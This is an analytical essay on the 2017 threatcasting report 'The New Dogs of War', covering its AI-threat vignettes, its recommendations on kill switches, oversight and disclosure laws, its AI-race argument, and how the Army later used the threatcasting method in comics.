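The third threat is "careless destabilization", which Johnson and colleagues describe as the widely accepted idea that AI will probably unsettle the economy, society and culture. People are careless when they track these dangers but do nothing to correct how AI is developed and used. Johnson and colleagues most fear economic disruption, a loss of trust in AI, and a cultural backlash against it.

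Most of the examples in *The New Dogs of War* involve deliberate attacks rather than carelessness. The report cites the 2015 leak of account details from the adultery site Ashley Madison, Yahoo's troubles and the 2017 cyberattacks on Ukraine and Europe. All of these involved hacking, and the report concedes that AI did not lead the 2017 attacks. (It wrongly says that Yahoo closed its doors. Verizon bought its main business.) It also describes a hypothetical adversary who hacks Siri or Alexa to nudge millions of users, which would be sabotage.

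The two vignettes that best fit the idea, "A Hole in the Heart" and "James and the Giant Truck", both come from the first day of the workshop. This may be because groups could write about a threat with no villain that day, and several did. On the second day every group had to have an adversary, and all ten worksheets include somebody who means harm.

### "A Hole in the Heart"

Harmony is a poor single mother in Nigeria whose six-month-old son, Aziza, dies. The AI doctors told her he had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, but none of the treatments worked. She discovers that babies across the country are dying with the same diagnosis, and that the AI doctors are not nearly as good as everyone believes. The foreign charities cannot see the source of the problem, and the government doesn't care.

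The vignette does not explain the flaw. The AI might have chosen bad treatments, or the babies might never have had sickle cell disease. The second possibility fits the story a little better, because the disease usually causes few symptoms in the first months of life and Aziza "had been sick longer than any six month old should be". If so, a blood test would have exposed the mistake. An AI trained mainly on data from patients in other countries could easily make this kind of error.

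The charities could quite plausibly miss the problem. Suppose an AI treats 10,000 babies, 200 of whom have an illness it cannot recognize. It could fail all 200, treat everyone else correctly and still have a success rate of 98%. Anyone who looked only at the average would think it worked very well. To find the fault, somebody would have to count results separately for each illness and region, and follow up on the babies who died.

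The story also illustrates trust, one of the themes Johnson and colleagues found across the worksheets. They argue that people trust digital technology from the start, whereas most people did not feel safe flying until after the Second World War. Many assume that an answer from Siri or Google must be true. Johnson and colleagues fear that if an adversary broke this trust, it might never return, and people might stop trusting other technologies too.

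Johnson and colleagues give no evidence that the loss of trust would be permanent, and the comparison with flying suggests otherwise, since people came to trust airplanes after years of crashes. Losing trust is also not always bad. In Harmony's case, the babies die while everyone trusts the AI, and losing that trust is the first step toward saving the others. Johnson and colleagues want people to question technology when its results make no sense, and they admit that the workshop groups struggled to find the right balance. Harmony could do little with this advice because, unlike the doctor in "Trust Fall", she lacks the medical training to judge a diagnosis, and she apparently has nowhere else to take her son.

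The story doesn't include how many babies the AI doctors have saved. If the alternative was no doctor, even a seriously flawed AI might do more good than harm. The right response would then be to fix it, with a warning about the illness it misses, rather than switch it off.

### "James and the Giant Truck"

In one scenario, James is a 55-year-old sanitation worker in Houston. Two-thirds of his colleagues have lost their jobs to self-driving trucks in six months. He still rides along to press a stop button if needed, but only because the city made a concession to the union. Then he reads that London has had to rehire its drivers after a series of unexplained safety incidents. Some people suspect the drivers' union. James starts to think about how to make Houston's trucks fail.

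In the worksheet, "AI Garbage Collection" by Group 4, James goes further. The trucks arrived in 2024, and he works half his former hours for lower hourly pay and has lost a promotion he had long expected. Part of his job is to record errors, such as a dumpster at the wrong angle, so that the system can learn from them, which also lets him teach it the wrong things. He and his colleagues learn from workers in other cities how to confuse the trucks with false data. He also commits small acts of sabotage, and the city pays him to fix the damage.

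James's motive is more interesting in the worksheet than in the vignette. In the worksheet, he earns money from the system's faults, so he does not want it to collapse. The city created the problem by cutting his hours and then paying him for repairs. A guaranteed wage until the trucks were ready would remove much of the temptation and probably cost less than watching him.

Group 4 did not consider this. Its three gates were for the vendor, Globex, to look for signs of tampering, for James to retrain, and for the city to change its rules to allow automated trucks. The last is not a defense, since it is the step that leads to James losing his job. The group seems to have switched between treating James as a victim of the AI and as a threat to it.

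At least four of the twelve worksheets from the first day are mainly about the loss of work. The others concern Miguel, the teenager who doubts the value of a degree; a fast-food worker in a big city; and a 14-year-old in a developing African country. Johnson and colleagues write that many of the workshop's futures showed adversaries exploiting the unrest that job losses cause, but none of these four has an outside adversary. The closest match is a story from the second day, in which a Mexican drug cartel uses social media to find vulnerable American teenagers. One is the daughter of an alcoholic who has just been laid off by a car parts distributor.

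Johnson and colleagues accept that automation will eliminate jobs, but they worry that alarming talk about it could do more damage than the losses themselves. They blame the media and companies that sell retraining for this talk, and want a "balanced counter-narrative" about education. This would not help James much, because he already understands his situation and is competing with dozens of former colleagues for a management job. Other groups had more practical ideas. The group that imagined the African teenager suggested taxing automation or giving companies incentives to keep some human workers, and the fast-food group suggested subsidizing critical jobs.

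### Does unintended harm count as a weapon?

Neither Harmony's story nor James's fits the usual meaning of a weapon, something a person uses to hurt or threaten somebody. Johnson and colleagues can include them only because their definition of weaponized AI contains the words "intentionally or otherwise". The table compares the three vignettes with two other worksheets that fall between them.

| Story | Who means harm | What the AI does | Is the AI a weapon? |
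|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI Weapons Factory" | The government, but not the researchers | Helps to attack neighboring states | Yes |
| A port in Galveston, Texas | Russia, but not the mayor | Lets contaminated food through | Yes |
| A metal factory in Louisiana | Possibly the employer | Moves sick workers to dangerous jobs | Only if the employer wants them gone |
| "A Hole in the Heart" | Nobody | Gives babies bad medical care | Only in the wide sense |
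| "James and the Giant Truck" | James | Takes his job, then becomes his target | Only in the wide sense, and because of the lost jobs |

Gill's case shows that "or otherwise" has a sensible use. He never intended to build a weapon, but the government intended to use his AI as one, so it would be absurd to exclude it because he meant well. The Louisiana factory case is harder to classify. An AI that assigns workers gets access to another AI's health insurance data and puts Meriam, who has asthma, with other ill employees in the riskiest part of the plant. The group called the link between the systems unintended, but also wrote that the aim was to make her sick enough to leave. The AI is a weapon against her if that was the employer's aim, and a dangerous product if it was not.

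The best argument for the wide definition is that an accident can harm a state as much as an attack. Parents who lose faith in their hospitals and government may not care whether a hacker or a careless programmer was responsible. Johnson and colleagues quote the 2015 National Security Strategy, which warns that fragile states can spread disease, weapons and refugees across borders. They add that instability starts locally and on a small scale. The report is about threats to the United States, and this spread of instability is the only obvious way the deaths of Nigerian babies could become one.

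Carelessness can also allow an attack. In the Galveston worksheet, the mayor rushes an AI into the port to improve the economy before the next election. A local startup wins the contract and saves money by buying a part from a Kremlin-sponsored supplier that no one checks properly. Contaminated food passes through the port and people start to die. Investigators cannot tell at first whether the cause is an attack or a fault, and officials then realize that they cannot trace other shipments from the previous 18 months. Russia carried out the attack, but better purchasing rules might have prevented it.

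These are good reasons for the same people to study accidents and attacks, and for security officials to care about badly made AI, but they don't justify calling badly made AI a weapon. By that standard a contaminated medicine or a badly designed bridge would be a weapon too, since either can kill people and damage trust in a government. The label could also lead to the wrong response. An army can help find a hidden robot factory, but Harmony needs a health ministry that tests AI doctors on Nigerian babies, and James needs a better deal from the city.

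## What the report recommended and how defense policy has used it

Johnson and colleagues address their recommendations to industry, government, academia, non-profits and individuals. They include no separate list for the Army, which helped produce the report. Many entries begin with a cautious verb such as "explore" or "consider", and none gives a deadline or a budget. According to the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), which announced the lab that February, each report would contain specific actions, outside indicators and milestones. The main text of *The New Dogs of War* has only the actions, so readers have to look for the outside indicators and milestones in the worksheets.

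### Advice for industry

Johnson and colleagues want companies to:

- build algorithms that check one another, for example by surrounding a main algorithm with one for ethics, one that looks at its effects on people, and a "detective"
- consider "kill" switches that temporarily disable or lock an AI without destroying it
- make sure that no one person has too much authority over data
- run whistleblower programs to protect people from blackmail

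*The New Dogs of War* also suggests that companies write a story in which an algorithm does harm, then another in which the same algorithm does good, though the workshop groups wrote only about harm.

Limits on access would probably have helped most in the report's own stories. Working alone, Harriet can apparently put code into the bank's trading bots, and Rahul can delete government records and alter the logs. If a colleague had to approve each change, the blackmailers would have to blackmail two people in the same office.

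A whistleblower program would help Harriet if it let her report the threat without losing her job over the video. Rahul is in a worse position because his secret is the offense that would end his career. He would need some promise of leniency before he came forward, and Johnson and colleagues do not discuss offering one.

Kill switches could even help an attacker. In the worksheet behind "Old Dogs. New Tricks.", Russia wants the Americans to abandon their supply AI just before a military operation, and a kill switch would make that easier. A kill switch is much safer to use when something else can take over. Group 67 planned for this in a second-day worksheet about malware that overheats the payment chips people carry under their skin. The group wanted the authorities to be able to shut the chips down in an emergency and shops to keep a cash register that works without them.

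### Advice for government and everyone else

The list for government has four main parts:

- debate international disclosure laws, under which anyone whom a hostile group approaches about using AI for harm would have to report it
- debate whether owners should register the hardware that AI runs on
- explore an international organization that would oversee AI development and make sure nobody weaponizes it
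- keep humans involved, for example through spot inspections at ports and human-controlled backups for checking employees' records

A disclosure law could backfire in a blackmail case. If Harriet waited a few days to report the man on the train, she would have broken the law, and he would have a second secret to use against her. The law would work better alongside the whistleblower programs, with protection for people who report late.

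*The New Dogs of War* recommends that academics teach ethics to people who develop AI, study its effects on work, and try to build an AI that can monitor other AIs. Non-profits should campaign for data protection laws and security standards, and teach consumers and workers to use AI safely. Individuals should ask how companies use their data, question results that seem wrong, and spread awareness to people without access to training.

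### From worksheet to recommendation

Several recommendations clearly come from the workshop, though they were changed along the way. The recommendation for an international organization comes from "Revenge of the Luddites - Yub Nub", the worksheet behind "The AI Weapons Factory". Group 1214 wrote that there "must be" such an organization by 2022. Johnson and colleagues kept most of the group's wording but asked governments only to "explore" creating one. They left out the group's bolder milestone for 2022 to 2026, an international organization that would centralize AI development.

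The port inspections match those in the Galveston worksheet, where a compromised part lets contaminated food through. Group 213 wanted the port to use AI to support human security staff instead of replacing them. Johnson and colleagues proposed a more practical version, with spot checks by people and separate AIs for inspecting goods, receiving them and providing security. One bad part would then be less likely to compromise the whole port.

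Another worksheet from the first day supports spot checks. Its main character, Mohamed Nakabale, runs control systems for Uganda's oil and gas industry. Criminals manipulate the AI to divert small amounts of fuel, and he finds out by randomly comparing what he asked for with what arrived.

The call for a national data protection law comes almost word for word from "The Automatic Spy". Group 8 did not say who should campaign for the law. Johnson and colleagues gave that job to non-profits, but did not include the law in their recommendations for government.

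Disclosure laws, hardware registration and whistleblower programs have no obvious source in the worksheets. The lab may have added them during the two months it spent expanding the actions.

### The argument for being first

Johnson and colleagues also argue that the United States must be the first country to develop "true" AI. They mention a "truly sentient" AI at one point but never define "true" AI, so it would be hard to tell which country had developed it first.

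*The New Dogs of War* warns that the winner of the race to bring AI to market might not share American values and would control the supply of AI. The United States could ban the foreign technology until it had its own version, but American companies might lose markets in the meantime. It could instead adopt the technology and try to patch it to make it safe and moral, but according to the report, such patches never work well. The report concludes that "we need to be first to the AI market."

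*The New Dogs of War* also claims that a lead of even a week would give a rival a significant advantage. This may echo Harris's talk, in which he estimated that a superintelligent machine could do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

Being first looks like the only solution because the argument leaves out negotiation, which the workshop had considered. Group 2, which took notes on Harris's talk, responded to the "unregulated race" for superintelligent AI with "Establish treaties (checks and balances)". The report's list for government also includes an international organization. Johnson and colleagues tell readers to assume that neither the United States nor a friendly country will win, but offer no real plan for that outcome.

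*The New Dogs of War* recommends that the government make basic AI research a funding priority, and compares the situation to 1941, when Britain and the United States were trying to build an atomic bomb before Hitler. It also recommends that researchers share what they learn. One proposal is to give a company like Amazon tax credits for sharing computing time with academics rather than for its own research.

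Open research may be a good idea because it lets outsiders find mistakes, but it is a poor way to protect a one-week lead. The Manhattan Project was kept secret to protect its lead. Harris had also called for something like a Manhattan Project, but to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI safely. He thought somebody would build the AI anyway.

Johnson and colleagues end by arguing that nobody should let storytellers, "or even this report", delay progress in AI, because dangerous knowledge can also do great good. Ernest Rutherford's work on the atom led to cancer treatments as well as bombs, and machine learning already helps doctors detect disease early. They add that H.G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic weapons, *The World Set Free*, did not stop research.

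The novel did affect how the physicist Leo Szilard handled his research, though. He had read it before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he arranged for the British Admiralty to keep his patent secret. Frightening stories can make researchers more careful without stopping their work, and that is presumably the purpose of threatcasting.

#### Does this feed the race?

One objection is that any government could make the same argument. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believe that a week's lead could decide the future, both have a reason to skip safety tests that take a month. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the risk of disaster. Rushing also makes it harder for developers to build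 in security and ethics from the start, as Johnson and colleagues want them to.

A defender of the report could reply that American restraint would not stop anyone else. The story in Group 4's second-day worksheet illustrates this well. Criminals use AI to manipulate Equicoin, a digital reserve currency. Pat, the Federal Reserve chair, finds that the Fed's own AI is much weaker because American policy had restricted the research. The president then has to consider asking a less friendly country for help. The group's first milestone was to protect this kind of research from policy restrictions, although one of its gates was for the government to regulate it.

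Group 4's story is a good argument for keeping up, but Pat needs a tool that works, whether or not the United States invented it first. Edward Moore Geist, whose 2016 article Johnson and colleagues quote, has a more consistent position. He thought an AI arms race had already begun and that AI researchers should help manage it. They could watch for new weapons, develop a culture of security, and start informal talks with foreign colleagues that might lead to arms control agreements. A country could do all of this while funding its own research.

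### Who has used the report?

There is little public evidence that people used *The New Dogs of War*. ABA Journal's *Experts 'threatcast' potential cybersecurity risks in 2027* announced that the lab would release the report on 12 September 2017, but most of the article is about the next workshop, where 80 people met in Washington. Its example of a company using the lab's work is Cisco's comic about hacked refrigerators, which came from the 2016 workshop.

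East Carolina University's library catalog lists the report by Johnson and colleagues with a link to a federal copy, and West Point's online repository added it in September 2023. These records show that people can find the report, but they aren't evidence that anyone in government acted on it.

There is no clear public evidence that the report changed defense policy. It could have influenced internal Army discussions, especially since several Army commands sent people to the workshop. A memo or budget request that adopted one of the recommendations and named the report as the reason would be better evidence than citations alone, because an officer may cite a report for a definition or an example after making up their mind.

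Evidence that the Army kept using the threatcasting method is much easier to find. The Army Cyber Institute planned two workshops a year for five years, and the one in February 2018 was about digital threats in space. The lab later turned to information warfare. The U.S. Army's *New graphic novellas to educate Soldiers, families on future cyber threats* identifies Robert Ross, an officer, as the institute's threatcasting project lead.

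### The Army's comics

The most visible product of the partnership is a series of comics. *Unfunny comics* (Crowder, 2018) describes the first four, which the institute and the lab made to teach young soldiers about digital threats. In one kind of plot, terrorists break into the military's supply systems. According to WORLD's *Color of war*, Vanatta said the comics were for junior soldiers and young officers. She wanted readers to consider that the next ten years might differ from the last 80.

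Vanatta also hoped to use the comics in teaching at West Point. In Inverse's *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, she called them an experiment and said she would show them to instructors over the summer to see if they would be useful in the fall. Her comments don't establish whether any instructor used them.

The Army Cyber Institute's *Engineering a Traitor* (2019) is the comic closest to the 2017 report. It is about new ways an enemy might recruit and radicalize American troops, a theme similar to that of Rahul's story in "The Automatic Spy." But the introduction credits the two partners' threatcasting research in general, so the comic did not necessarily come from *The New Dogs of War*.

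Another comic, *Invisible Force*, came out in July 2020. In it, a fictional country called Donovia spreads rumors that vaccines for a virus are poisonous and fakes videos of events that never happened. Army Times' *Invisible Force graphic novel shows the possible future of cyber warfare* (2020) quotes one of the comic's advisers, Major Jessica Dawson, who said that trust needs repair and "constant maintenance". She was more hopeful than Johnson and colleagues, who feared that lost trust might never return.

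### Objections to military fiction

One objection to military-funded fiction is that it rarely makes the military the villain. The second-day worksheets fit this pattern, since none of the ten groups made the US government its adversary. The adversaries they chose include Russia, a Chinese commander, a Mexican cartel and France, which hires criminals to break into an offshore currency exchange to track terrorists. France is the only American ally among the adversaries, and it did not get a vignette. Leaving out the US government is a serious gap in a study of surveillance, because a government's own linked records create the danger in "The Automatic Spy".

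Stories can also make unlikely events seem likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, they reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The extra detail made the story easier to believe. The threatcasting form tells groups that "The power is in the details", which is good advice for writing a story but can lead a group to overestimate the risk it describes.

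The comics are presented as a way to start conversations rather than as forecasts, which partly answers these objections. The introduction to *Engineering a Traitor* calls its vision dystopian and says that exploring such futures inspires people to build a better one. Vanatta also points out that the Army has often used comics and fiction to explain difficult ideas.

Nobody can check a comic about the next decade the way a soldier could check the maintenance advice in older Army comics against a real truck. Comics about the future would be more useful if each ended with a rough estimate of how likely its main event was and a note of which parts were already possible.

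### The recommendations and the politics of 2026

Some of the 2017 recommendations now have counterparts in law, but there is no sign that the report inspired those laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A California law already in force allows 15 days and protects whistleblowers.

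These laws require a few large developers to report. The disclosure laws that Johnson and colleagues had in mind would apply to anyone whom a criminal or a hostile state asked to misuse AI, and would require a report before any harm occurred. Harriet's bank is not a large AI developer, so the New York law would probably not help her. New York also registers developers, whereas the 2017 proposal was to register hardware.

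The idea of an international organization has made less progress. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

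The proposed compact overlaps with the 2017 advice to keep humans involved, but human control alone would not prevent weaponization. The government in "The AI Weapons Factory" could keep full control of its AI while using it to invade its neighbors. The compact would also need to prohibit such use, and its signatories would need a way to detect it.
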